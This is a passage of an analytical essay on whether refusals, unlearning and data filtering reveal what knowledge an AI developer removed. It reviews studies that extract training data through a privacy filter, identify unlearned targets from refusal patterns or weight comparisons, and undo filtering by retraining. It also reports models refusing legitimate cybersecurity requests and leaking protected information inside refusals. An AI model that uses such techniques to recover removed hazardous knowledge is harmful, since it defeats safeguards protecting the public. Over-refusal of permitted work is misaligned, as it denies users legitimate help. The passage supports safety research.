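US government agencies face the same problem when someone requests records whose existence is secret. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to try to raise a Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. After the press reported the story, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to persuade news organisations not to publish it. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such records.

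An ordinary refusal to release a file confirms that the file exists, much as a blank cell in a table confirms that a number is being hidden. An agency can avoid this by refusing to say whether the file exists, which lawyers now call a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency may reply this way, but said that it must publicly justify doing so in as much detail as it can.

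A Glomar response only works if the agency also uses it when it has no records. Suppose an agency has secret contacts at 10 of 100 universities. If it says "no records" about the other 90 and gives a Glomar response about the 10, anyone who asks about all 100 can identify the 10. The agency has to give the same reply about every university, which means withholding 90 truthful and apparently harmless answers. The same appeals court accepted this argument in *Gardels v. CIA* (1982), a case about the University of California. It reasoned that if the CIA had to identify the universities where it had no covert contacts, foreign intelligence services could concentrate on the rest.

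*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) states a similar condition for databases. Information is confidential only if the system would give the same answers for some database that contains no secrets. The agency reveals less than this condition allows, because it gives everybody the same reply. The job applicants' database would have to do the same to keep an employer's estimate at 2%.

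A Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, can't protect something the government has already disclosed. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's Glomar response to a request for records about drone strikes. The president and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public, so it was no longer plausible that the agency had no interest in them. The CIA could still argue for withholding particular records. Similarly, an AI company that has announced it blocks virology can't keep that fact secret by refusing to confirm or deny it, though it might still withhold the details.

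### A filter that confirmed what it hid

An early example of a refusal giving away information in an AI product came from a privacy filter. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so some developers added a filter that blocked any output exactly matching that data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter could reveal more about the training data than the model would have without it.

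As in the example of the three firms, the decision to refuse depended directly on the hidden fact. The filter blocked a passage because it was in the training data, so a block confirmed that it was there. The filter let the researchers tell almost perfectly whether a given text had been in the training data. Without it, an outsider would have had to judge from the model's behaviour, which is unreliable because models don't memorise all their training data.

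The researchers tested this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with millions of users. They found the exact date its training data ended by sending it requests and reading its output, without access to its internals. In a separate experiment with a public language model, they were given the beginning of a text and recovered private keys, the secret codes that computers use to prove their identity, from the model's training data. The filter, which was meant to prevent such leaks, made this possible even for keys the model had not memorised.

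Debenedetti and colleagues used public data and assumed there were no defences against this kind of leak. They also found that filters can reveal information about other users. Some filters look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, so whether they block one person's request can depend on what somebody else has asked.

Filters for hazardous knowledge usually classify the subject of a conversation instead of looking for exact matches with training documents, so a block doesn't confirm that any particular document was in the training data. If the filter reads only the user's question, it would make the same decision whether or not the model knew the answer. If it reads the model's draft answer, a block suggests that the draft contained something the filter classified as hazardous. The draft may still have been wrong, since the filter doesn't necessarily check facts.

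*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports a cruder kind of leak. In its experiments, AI models that had already been given a protected piece of information received requests designed to extract it. The information appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials. The model complied in 25 of these, but in the other 27 it refused and quoted the information in its refusal. Counting refusals would have scored those 27 trials as successes. The leaks were concentrated in a few of the nine setups tested, and three setups had none.

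### When refusals are learned

Unlike a database, which refuses according to a written rule, a chatbot learns from examples when to refuse, and even its developer can't list every question it will turn down. Like any other gap, a refusal is weaker evidence if the model often refuses for no good reason.

Someone who knows a model's exact instructions may still be unable to predict its refusals or explain them afterwards. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives a harmless example in which the researchers told GPT-4o to reveal the subject of a research symposium only to someone with the correct access phrase. The user gave the correct phrase, and the model refused anyway.

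*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 291 (12.2%). The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one whose developer emphasised safety. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same but avoided such words.

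A refusal caused by a word in the question reveals little about what the model knows. The user already knows which words they used, so they learn only that one of them triggers a refusal. A crude keyword rule resembles a simulatable refusal in this respect, and both turn away many harmless questions.

Inconsistency gives less protection against someone who compares many refusals, because deliberate refusals recur on the same subjects while accidental ones vary with the wording of a question. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) studied political censorship through refusals and found that models' reluctance extended from organising collective action to criticising the government. The pattern did not simply match the state's own censorship system, but it was consistent enough to show which broad political subjects were sensitive. It could not show whether the developers had chosen each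 subject on purpose.

The same research found that when models declined to help in Chinese, they were more likely to deflect the question than to refuse outright. Deflecting is the closest a chatbot comes to a database that returns a false "don't know". A study that counted only explicit refusals would have missed much of this behaviour, and an ordinary user might miss it too. But as with the database's false answer, people who rely on the model may not realise they need to look elsewhere.

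The wording of a refusal may also matter. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without any explanation were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, which is more helpful to users with innocent questions. But an explanation fitted to the question can reveal which part of it triggered the refusal. Using the same sentence every time avoids this, which is also why the CIA gives a standard reply.

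A chatbot's refusal usually reveals less than a database's because the questions people ask a chatbot tend to have more possible answers. When a question has only two or three possible answers, a refusal that rules out one or two of them may reveal the truth. A chatbot's refusal to explain a hazardous procedure rules out almost nothing, because there are so many possible explanations. It may confirm that the subject is sensitive without giving the user the procedure.

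The risk is greater when the user already has a specific guess and wants to check it. A filter that blocked only correct guesses would confirm them, as the filter on training data did. If it also blocks wrong guesses on the same subject, the user can't tell from a refusal whether their guess was right.

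## What altered models show about what was removed

Researchers can test the first two premises by altering a model themselves. They can then give an observer limited access to the altered model and score the observer's guesses against what they removed.

Researchers working on unlearning for privacy saw the problem before anyone applied the technique to hazardous knowledge. In *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warned that a model may behave so oddly after unlearning that it reveals which data it has lost. They call this the Streisand effect and credit the point to earlier work. To avoid the effect, they want the altered model to behave like one trained from scratch without the deleted data.

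The goal of imitating a model that never saw the removed data suits personal data better than hazardous knowledge. A model that never saw one person's photographs behaves normally, since it never saw most other people's photographs either. But a model that never saw any text on a branch of virology has a gap in its knowledge of virology, and unlearning that imitated this model perfectly would reproduce the gap.

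### A trace in ordinary answers

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small classifier could tell an altered language model from the original. They removed WMDP's subjects with either RMU or NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a model away from its former answers. The classifier received either the model's written replies or the internal numbers the model uses to pick each word. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even when the questions were unrelated to the removed subjects, and it did better on larger models.

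Some results fall well below the 90% figure. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives separate results for a classifier that saw only written replies to general-knowledge questions. After RMU, the classifier was right 96% of the time for a model with 34 billion parameters, 79% for one with 8 billion and 54% for one with 7 billion, when guessing would have been right half the time. After NPO, which damages a model more broadly, it was right at least 99% of the time even for the smallest model. In an earlier abstract, Chen and colleagues reported high accuracy on unrelated questions only for large models.

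The trace in ordinary answers differs from the garbled text that these models often produce on the removed subjects. The classifier did little better than chance on other subjects when it was trained only on replies about the removed ones. To do better, it also needed training on ordinary replies, in which a person might notice nothing wrong.

This training is also the main reason to doubt that the result matters much in practice. The classifier learned from labelled replies by both versions of a model, and someone who has both versions already knows that one is altered. An outsider with a single model would need a classifier trained on other models. Chen and colleagues report that their classifiers generalize well between models when given the models' internal numbers, but according to Papernotes, one trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model transferred poorly.

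Even a perfect classifier would establish only the first premise. Chen and colleagues also tested whether statistics of a model's output could show that a particular question belonged to the forget set. According to Papernotes, the test was over 70% accurate. For an observer with a long list of questions, this is a weak clue. Suppose one question in 1,000 comes from the forget set and the test is right 70% of the time for both kinds of question. A question the test picks out then has about a 0.2% chance of coming from the forget set, up from 0.1%.

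### Damage near the target

Unlearning also destroys knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for this damage in four altered models with 7 billion parameters each. RMU had removed knowledge of hazardous biology from one model, and other methods had removed material on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons from the other three.

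The researchers generated harmless questions from keywords in the removed material and threw out any whose answers were in that material. A second language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10. None of the original models' replies got the lowest score, but after unlearning, between 32% and 75% did, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

For the biology model the figure was 46%, or 48 of 105 questions. The model couldn't even coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. Yet its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. A developer who checked the model with standard exams would have seen almost no sign that it answered virology questions with nonsense.

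Ko and colleagues also collected a second set of questions for each model, chosen because the altered model failed them. Between 82% and 99% of the replies in the final sets got the lowest score, but because of this selection, the percentages are not failure rates. For the biology model, the questions stayed close to the subject that RMU had removed. Ko and colleagues suggest that this is because RMU took out specialised knowledge and left general abilities mostly intact. Someone who mapped the failures would probably have identified the general subject, though failures on harmless questions, like the virology one, would have made its exact limits harder to find.

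It is difficult to fix an altered model's failures on harmless questions. When Ko and colleagues retrained one model on the harmless questions it had failed, it could answer most of them again, but 10% or 90% of its replies to the original harmful requests became harmful again, depending on the retraining method. They also added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. The model no longer gave harmful replies, but it failed new harmless questions in each of three rounds.

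Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, measured the damage from inside a model. The method comes from criminal investigation, where an examiner mentions a true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to it. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and checked whether the correct option stood out in their internal numbers. The correct option would stand out 25% of the time by chance. It typically stood out 28% to 40% of the time on questions the models didn't know how to answer.

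In one experiment, Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from a model with 9 billion parameters. The correct option then stood out for 34% of cybersecurity questions, lower than the 42% for cybersecurity questions the model had not known before the removal. The share also fell for biology, from 91% to 68%, and for chemistry, from 76% to 51%, but an observer with the weights could still have seen that cybersecurity was affected most.

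This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing which dangerous field a developer removed, but it rests on a single run. Models altered by other researchers lost knowledge too widely to show the same pattern. The method also cannot distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had, so an observer without the original for comparison might conclude that the altered model had always been poor at cybersecurity.

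Dingeto's method can show whether a model still contains an answer, which a user can't tell from a refusal. In three models that researchers had altered to withhold knowledge they still contained, the correct option stood out 85% to 93% of the time. Someone with the weights could therefore tell whether an answer had been hidden or removed, unless the developer had trained the model to defeat this particular test, as Dingeto did with one model.

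### One question in five

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, gave their observer a much narrower problem. They made a model with 7 billion parameters unlearn a single question and its answer, about either an invented author or a real public figure. The observer then had to pick the unlearned question out of five. The study covered 258 altered models, and the main comparison used 101 of them.

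The observer's success depended almost entirely on access:

| What the observer could use | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 20% |
| The altered model's written answers | 22.5% |
| The altered model's probabilities for its words | 22.7% |
| Probabilities from both the original and the altered model | 49.3% |
| The altered model's weights | 99% |

The altered models' written answers were nearly useless for identifying what had been removed, because they were still plausible. Deepak and colleagues had continued the unlearning until a model gave a different but believable answer to the removed question and answered neighbouring questions as before. GPT-4, acting as the observer, read one answer to each of the five questions. Most of the models had lost a fact about an invented author, so GPT-4 could not know that a believable answer was false.

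The text may still have contained a faint clue. In a harder version of the test, where all five questions were about the same person, GPT-4 put the right question among its first two choices 52% of the time, compared with 40% by chance.

Access to the original model helped because a low probability may mean only that a question is obscure and hard for any model. A drop from the original model's probability suggests that the model's knowledge was altered. Gaps that removal did not cause also limit what an outsider can infer from a refusal, and comparison with an earlier version of the model partly solves this problem.

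With access to the weights, the observer still picked the right question 98% of the time when there were 1,000 candidates instead of five. In another test, the observer chose from the whole collection of 2,878 questions about public figures and picked the right one for 27 of 30 models.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers stored the change. They left the original weights unchanged and put all of it in a small set of add-on weights, which the observer could examine separately. With information from the original weights alone, the observer was right only 33% of the time. Deepak and colleagues expect similar results when a developer changes weights throughout the model, but left that test for later work.

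More thorough removal made the target easier to identify. The observer's first choice led the second by a wider margin when the researchers removed 20 facts about the same subject instead of one, and when they continued the unlearning longer. Deepak and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, though they warn that the trade-off may not apply to every unlearning method. If it does, a developer who tries harder to prevent content leakage will increase target leakage to anyone who has the weights.

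### Finding a name from refusals

In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), Au, Kurmanji and colleagues report a far higher success rate for an observer who saw only text. They removed a group of questions about one target from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The target was a single name in two of their test sets and a connected pair of names in the third. All three unlearning methods they used lead a model to refuse the removed questions or to say it doesn't know.

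The observer had the questions that the researchers had kept, but not the original model or the removed questions. The kept questions showed how people usually ask about the subject and contained every name that could have been the target.

| Test set | Possible targets | Questions the observer could ask | Correct target found | Removed questions recovered | Recovered questions that were correct |
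|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs of names | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 100% | 87% | 58% |

A casual user would have done much worse than the observer in the table. When the researchers chose the same number of questions at random, they found the target in 85% of runs on DUSK, 30% on PISTOL and 19% on TOFU. Part of the difficulty was that the models also refused questions about names close to the target. On PISTOL, even asking all 18,216 possible questions led to the wrong pair in 11% of cases. The observer used fewer questions more effectively, so the extra refusals made the target harder to find but did not hide it.

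The figures for recovered questions are less impressive than those for targets. A question counted as recovered if another language model judged the observer's question to be on the same topic, even if the wording was quite different. An observer who had the right name could also recover nearly all of the removed questions simply by listing every standard question about that name, though the list would include many that the researchers had never removed.

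Au and colleagues give more weight to the share of removed questions that the observer recovered, because they assume that the observer wants to expose as much as possible and can tolerate false alarms. But the last column of the table better shows how much the refusals revealed about individual questions. On TOFU, about two in five questions on the observer's list were false alarms.

Two of the three unlearning methods, NPO and DPO (direct preference optimization), made models also refuse many harmless questions near the target. The observer recovered 94% of the removed questions with NPO and 97% with DPO, but only 53% and 59% of the questions it listed had been removed. The third method, LUNAR, makes a model treat a removed question like one it never knew how to answer. With LUNAR, the observer recovered fewer of the removed questions, 78%, but 80% of its list was correct. Refusals of harmless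 questions made each refusal weaker evidence of removal, as Bayes' rule predicts, but no method prevented the observer from finding the target.

Au and colleagues also removed questions about two names at once from models in the DUSK and TOFU tests. The observer always ranked the two true names above all others. But it didn't know how many names to look for, and it got the number right in only 26 of 36 runs. If a developer removes many separate subjects, outsiders may therefore be unsure how many were removed, though two names are too few to show how quickly this uncertainty grows.

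### Why refusals reveal more than wrong answers

Deepak and colleagues' observer learned almost nothing from the models' written replies, while Au and colleagues' observer found the target every time. The most likely reason is that the models in the first experiment replaced right answers with plausible wrong ones, while those in the second refused or said they didn't know. Anyone can notice a refusal among questions that a model normally answers, but only a reader who knows the true birthplace can recognize a false one. Similarly, readers of a census table can see which cells were left blank but not which households were swapped.

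The observers also had very different amounts of evidence. GPT-4 read five answers, only one of which the removal had affected. Au and colleagues' observer could ask at least 500 questions, and many of the refusals it received pointed to the same name. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference contributed. But Au and colleagues expect their method to work less well on models that lose an answer without visibly changing their behaviour.

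Refusals also explain the most striking result in their paper. After the researchers used NPO on the PISTOL questions, the three models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the observer recovered an average of 96% of the removed questions across the models. A standard test of unlearning compares a model's reply with the forgotten answer, so a refusal gets a perfect score. But the observer can treat the same refusal as a sign that the question was among those removed. A developer who saw almost no content leakage in the replies could therefore conclude that the unlearning was a complete success, despite severe target leakage.

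A second measure suggests that the same three models had not lost the answers entirely. It is based on the probability they assigned to the answers they were meant to forget, and they averaged 0.51, where a lower number means more complete forgetting. The text-only observer couldn't see these probabilities, but someone with more access might have found content leakage as well.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of information removed. Au and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes the connection between a patient and HIV treatment from a medical assistant. If the assistant refuses only questions that mention both, the refusal itself reveals the connection. Refusing a question about a hazardous procedure usually reveals much less, so the 96% result is more alarming for medical records than for hazardous knowledge.

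### Comparing an altered model with the original

In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images or videos from written descriptions. They used published unlearning methods to erase between one and 20 everyday objects, so that a model would no longer depict them. They gave an observer the weights from before and after removal, along with a long list of ordinary words that included the names of the erased objects. To succeed, the observer had to name every erased object and nothing else, without knowing how many there were.

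The method succeeded every time in most of the settings the researchers tried. Its lowest success rates were 94% for image models and 90% for video models, in settings where they had erased several objects at once. The observer never looked at any images, so it didn't matter how well the altered model suppressed the erased objects in its output.

Looking at the images was much less informative. For four of the erasure methods, Deng and colleagues also tested an observer who compared pictures from the two versions and knew how many objects to look for. This observer identified a single erased object 76% to 92% of the time, depending on the method, but only 16% to 52% of the objects when five were erased. Erasing one object can change a model's pictures of others, so the more objects the researchers erased, the harder it was to tell them from objects changed as a side effect.

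The near-perfect results apply only where the original weights are public, in which case the altered version protects little. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases certain people's faces for privacy. Anyone can still use the original model to depict those people, but the original alone doesn't reveal whom the company chose to protect. Similarly, if a model with hazardous knowledge is already public, an outsider can question it directly instead of recovering the knowledge from the altered version. Comparing the two would additionally show only which parts of that knowledge the developer considered most dangerous, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

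A developer can avoid this comparison by never releasing the original weights. Data filtering may also help, because filtered and unfiltered models are trained separately, so their weights probably differ everywhere, not just in places connected with the removed subject. Their outputs could still reveal what was removed. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes a way to extract removed data from a language model when outsiders can get probabilities from the versions before and after the removal, even if the developer retrained the model from scratch without that data.

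### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies tested whether an observer could discover which part of a dangerous field a developer had removed, and none examined a frontier language model that the public uses. The experiments on identifying a target used invented people, public figures and everyday objects. The experiments on dangerous subjects measured whether somebody had altered a model or how far the damage had spread, and the researchers knew the subject from the start. Deepak and colleagues list WMDP among the material that future work could cover.

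An invented author is an unusually easy target to define, because a question either mentions the author's name or doesn't. A dangerous part of biology may have no agreed name, and no clear line separates questions about it from questions about ordinary medicine. Li and colleagues' forget set for biology was a collection of research papers, which an observer could not describe with a single word from a list.

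The observers also had a lot of help. They started with five questions, a few hundred names or a vocabulary that was sure to include the answer. They knew that someone had removed something, and almost everything else in the model worked normally. A commercial model, by contrast, also has many gaps that don't come from deliberate removal.

Companies can also see what people ask their models. Au and colleagues' observer needed up to 5,000 questions about a narrow subject, and the model refused to answer most of the questions that helped. On a commercial service, the company might notice this pattern, or the observer might reach a usage limit. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ask as many questions as they like.

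The methods of removal also differ. All the experiments that tried to identify a target used unlearning, whereas developers' public descriptions of their strongest products mostly mention data filtering, trained refusals and separate classifiers. Au and colleagues' results probably carry over best to trained refusals, because their observer relied on refusals as evidence. Deepak and colleagues' results with weights may not carry over to a filtered model at all, because filtering happens before training and leaves no later change in the weights to detect.

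It is hard to predict how the results would change with scale. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were easier to recognise as altered, and Deepak and colleagues found that removing more facts about one subject left a stronger trace. Both findings suggest that a frontier model could reveal more about what was removed than the small ones did. But a larger field has many more possible targets, and an error rate that hardly matters with five candidates can produce thousands of false alarms with 100,000. The largest language model in these studies had 34 billion parameters and was used only in tests of whether a model had been altered.

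The neighbouring questions would be the hardest advantage for an outsider to reproduce. Au and colleagues took theirs from their own retain set. In a real science, only a specialist would know which questions surround a missing one and which of those a competent model should be able to answer. Au and colleagues suggest that a language model might supply the names and questions instead, which would make the task easier for a novice, but they left this for future research.

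## Whether knowing where a gap lies yields the knowledge

Even if an outsider overcomes these obstacles and learns exactly which subject a developer removed, the argument still requires that the subject be new to them and that knowing it help them recover the content. A reader of a census table can sometimes recover a missing number by subtraction alone. But with a language model, an outsider can look for the content in the altered model, in another version of the same model or in the published literature, and the chances of recovering it differ greatly among the three.

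### Facts without totals

Researchers could rebuild the 2010 census records because the census tables described everyone by a fixed list of attributes and held many exact figures that had to add up. Technical knowledge in a model mostly doesn't meet these conditions.

The census figures accurately described the Bureau's file, but a model's answers vary in accuracy, and the wrong ones often read as well as the right ones. An outsider who treated a wrong answer as fact could rule out the truth without noticing. Someone who inferred a missing fact from a model's other answers would also reproduce its mistakes, just as a solver given noisy census tables recovered the noisy records.

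Removed knowledge also lacks a fixed list of possibilities. With the census, a solver could go through every kind of person the categories allowed. The missing part of a laboratory procedure might be an ingredient, a duration, the order of two steps or a warning that the obvious method fails, and nobody can list every possibility in advance. Some gaps are narrower. A cook whose bread recipe lacks only the oven temperature can try the few temperatures that other recipes use, but has no such list if the whole method is missing.

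Some technical facts do have totals. A chemical equation must have the same atoms on both sides, so a reader can partly fill in a textbook equation for burning methane that has one product missing:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + ?

Subtraction leaves four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms. They could form two molecules of water, which is the right answer, or one molecule each of hydrogen peroxide and hydrogen. Even the complete equation omits the temperature, equipment and order of steps that a person would need to carry out a less familiar reaction.

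An outsider could also calculate which census blocks had only one solution, and so know which rebuilt records to trust. No such calculation exists for a partly known procedure. Usually the only way to check a guess is to try it, which takes equipment and skill.

### Neighbouring facts

A removed fact may be linked to facts the model still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A developer makes a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. If the model still knows that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both, anyone can infer the missing fact.

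To prevent this, the developer has to break every chain of facts that leads to the target. Wang and colleagues rate a chain by its weakest link:

confidence in a chain = the lowest confidence the model has in any fact in the chain

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% confident that he is Ginny's. It is 80% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 95% that she is Ginny's. The confidence of each chain is the lower of its two figures, so it is 70% for the chain through Arthur and 80% for the chain through Molly. Removing one fact from each chain breaks both. Wang and colleagues choose the set of facts with the lowest total confidence, because they assume the model loses less when it forgets something it was unsure of. Here the model would forget that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is Ron's mother.

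This is almost the same problem as choosing complementary blanks for a table, but a statistical agency has every equation, so it can check its work exactly. Wang and colleagues have to search the model for chains, and they acknowledge that a single search may miss some. Missed chains matter because tests that ignore linked facts often greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten, according to an earlier paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025).

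A model may also infer the removed knowledge itself. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance from "City 50337" to cities at least 2,000 km away. No statement named the city, but the trained model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. If a model can do this with a hazardous fact, an outsider can ask for the fact without knowing that a developer removed it.

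However, the example is unusually similar to a census table. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, and the model had about 5,000 slightly inaccurate ones for each city. The label "City 50337" also marked one definite thing to identify, as a labelled blank cell does. The researchers called the ability unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks they gave to both, so the much stronger models of 2026 may do better still.

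The sibling relationship and the identity of a city are also single facts. Someone trying to cause harm would usually need a whole capability, made up of many facts and the judgement to use them. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning suits privacy better than hazardous knowledge because a person's record is a specific item that a developer can identify, whereas a capability can rest on harmless knowledge that the model keeps. This makes a capability hard to remove completely and hard for an outsider to recover from one or two neighbouring facts.

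### Suppressed or absent

An outsider doesn't need to infer the missing knowledge from the gap if the model still contains it. Researchers have recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* takes this as evidence that the methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it. An outsider who finds a gap in such a model may therefore be able to recover the content, whereas a model that never saw the content has nothing to recover.

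O'Brien and colleagues tested the second kind of model. Their unfiltered model, trained on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), got about half of the public WMDP biology questions right. They also trained filtered models of the same size on the same amount of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that never shows the answer options together.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on the kind of biology papers they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They also report that other researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

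Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text made it clearer which knowledge was suppressed and which was absent. This training restored none of the hazardous biology in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes hazardous text. The encyclopedia text was not about hazardous biology, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the model.

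In the first test, by contrast, the researchers supplied the content. They could teach a filtered model the missing biology only because they already had the papers. They also supplied the content when they asked the models questions based on 1,000 paper abstracts. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. They added that a model with a search tool probably offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person could use the tool directly.

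Rathi and Radford measured the missing knowledge in terms of computing power. Their largest model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole medical documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Filtering out words and phrases was also about ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

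Filtering held up much better than the alternatives in both studies, but undoing it can still be cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that retraining O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost under $100. This estimate assumes that the person has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and the paper notes that some people have neither.

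They also ran an experiment with models that learn from protein sequences, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others without viral proteins, then tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much accuracy on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on other proteins. The gap therefore became easier to detect as the models grew, but the filtered models still could not reveal the removed sequences, which were never in their training data. Retraining on those sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

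Filtering does little to stop someone who already has the right material. A precise account of what a developer filtered could help someone assemble that material, which is the most direct way target leakage could lead to a working capability. But the account would have to be much more precise than anything outsiders have inferred from a filtered model's answers in published experiments.

### Before and after

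An earlier or unfiltered version of a model is a second possible source. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* concerns exact unlearning, in which a developer retrains a model from scratch without the deleted data. Researchers widely regard this as the best form of removal because the deleted data has no influence on the new model. But observers extracted removed data more successfully, in some cases twice as often, when they could get word probabilities from both the old and new versions. The tests covered several standard benchmarks, including WMDP, and a simulated set of medical diagnoses.

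Comparing a model with its retrained version allows the same kind of subtraction that makes census tables vulnerable. If a firm publishes its exact wage bill every month, and one worker leaves while nobody else's pay changes, anyone can work out what that worker earned. This takes both figures, and calculating the second one perfectly doesn't prevent it. A retrained model similarly differs from the old one because of the missing data, although chance differences in training make the comparison far less exact than one between wage bills.

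The finding is more worrying for privacy than for hazardous knowledge. Someone who can compare the model's versions from before and after the removal can question the older one directly, and the material removed for WMDP's biology section is mostly published papers. But a patient's diagnosis may not be available anywhere else, and the comparison could single it out from everything else in the older model.

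### Whether the location is news

The remaining source is the literature, which is the main one for filtered models. Developers filter text they have collected, mostly from the public web, so much of what they remove is still available to anyone who knows what to look for. The value of a gap therefore depends on whether an outsider can learn something new from it about where to look.

Evo 2, a well-known biology model, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its developers disclosed the gap in its knowledge themselves, writing in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) that they had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues then checked that the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the genetic sequences of the excluded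 viruses poorly. For viruses that infect humans, its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins.

Anyone can repeat these checks, because the developers released the model and its training data. The first two premises therefore hold as firmly as they do for a blank cell. But the third fails, because the developers announced what they excluded and nobody needs to test Evo 2 to learn it. The excluded group also covers viruses of every organism whose cells have nuclei, including tomatoes and mushrooms, so the exclusion doesn't show which viruses are dangerous.

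A narrower exclusion would reveal more. The researchers who filtered protein data sorted viral proteins into nested sets, the widest covering all viruses and the narrowest covering a much smaller group of pathogens of concern. A developer who left out only the narrowest set would keep more useful data but would also publish a judgement about which viruses matter most. The researchers trained models only on data filtered with the wider sets, so they didn't test what the narrowest exclusions would do.

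Filters for text are less precise. In the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter discarded 9.36% of the documents, while the milder version, which used a classifier, discarded 4.96%. So the classifier classified nearly half of what the strict filter discarded as harmless. An outsider with a complete list of the discarded documents would still have had to separate the dangerous ones from many harmless ones.

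### How much searching a pointer saves

How much a pointer helps also depends on how hard it is to check each candidate. In the invented field of 100,000 topics, 100 are dangerous, and the model has gaps on 90% of the dangerous topics and 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose a searcher checks the candidates in random order and can recognise a dangerous topic after an hour's reading. Suppose the developer has also announced a category of 2,000 topics, which includes 80 of the dangerous ones.

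| What the searcher uses | Topics to check | Dangerous topics among them | Average hours to find the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 | 990 |
| Gaps alone | 1,089 | 90 | 12 |
| The announced category alone | 2,000 | 80 | 25 |
| The category and precise gaps | 91 | 72 | 1.3 |
| The category and imprecise gaps | 1,032 | 72 | 14 |

Without the announcement, knowing where the gaps are saves the searcher almost 1,000 hours. With it, the saving is at most about 23 hours, because knowing the category already rules out most of the harmless topics. The last row assumes that removal also damaged the model's knowledge of half the harmless topics in the category, much as unlearning damaged knowledge of introductory virology in Li and colleagues' model. The saving is then about 11 hours.

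The searcher in the example can recognise a dangerous topic after an hour's reading. A novice can't, so a shorter list might be of little use to them, and a specialist already knows much of what it would show. The list is most useful to someone in between, such as a scientist from a neighbouring field who can follow the literature but doesn't know which parts of it matter.

The saving grows in proportion to the time each check takes. If checking a topic took a week instead of an hour, precise gaps within the announced category would save about 23 weeks, which might matter to a determined group. But finding the topic would still be only the first step, as it was for Flyorov.

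### How much information helps

Trials with volunteers give some idea of how much work remains once someone knows the subject. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety classifiers.

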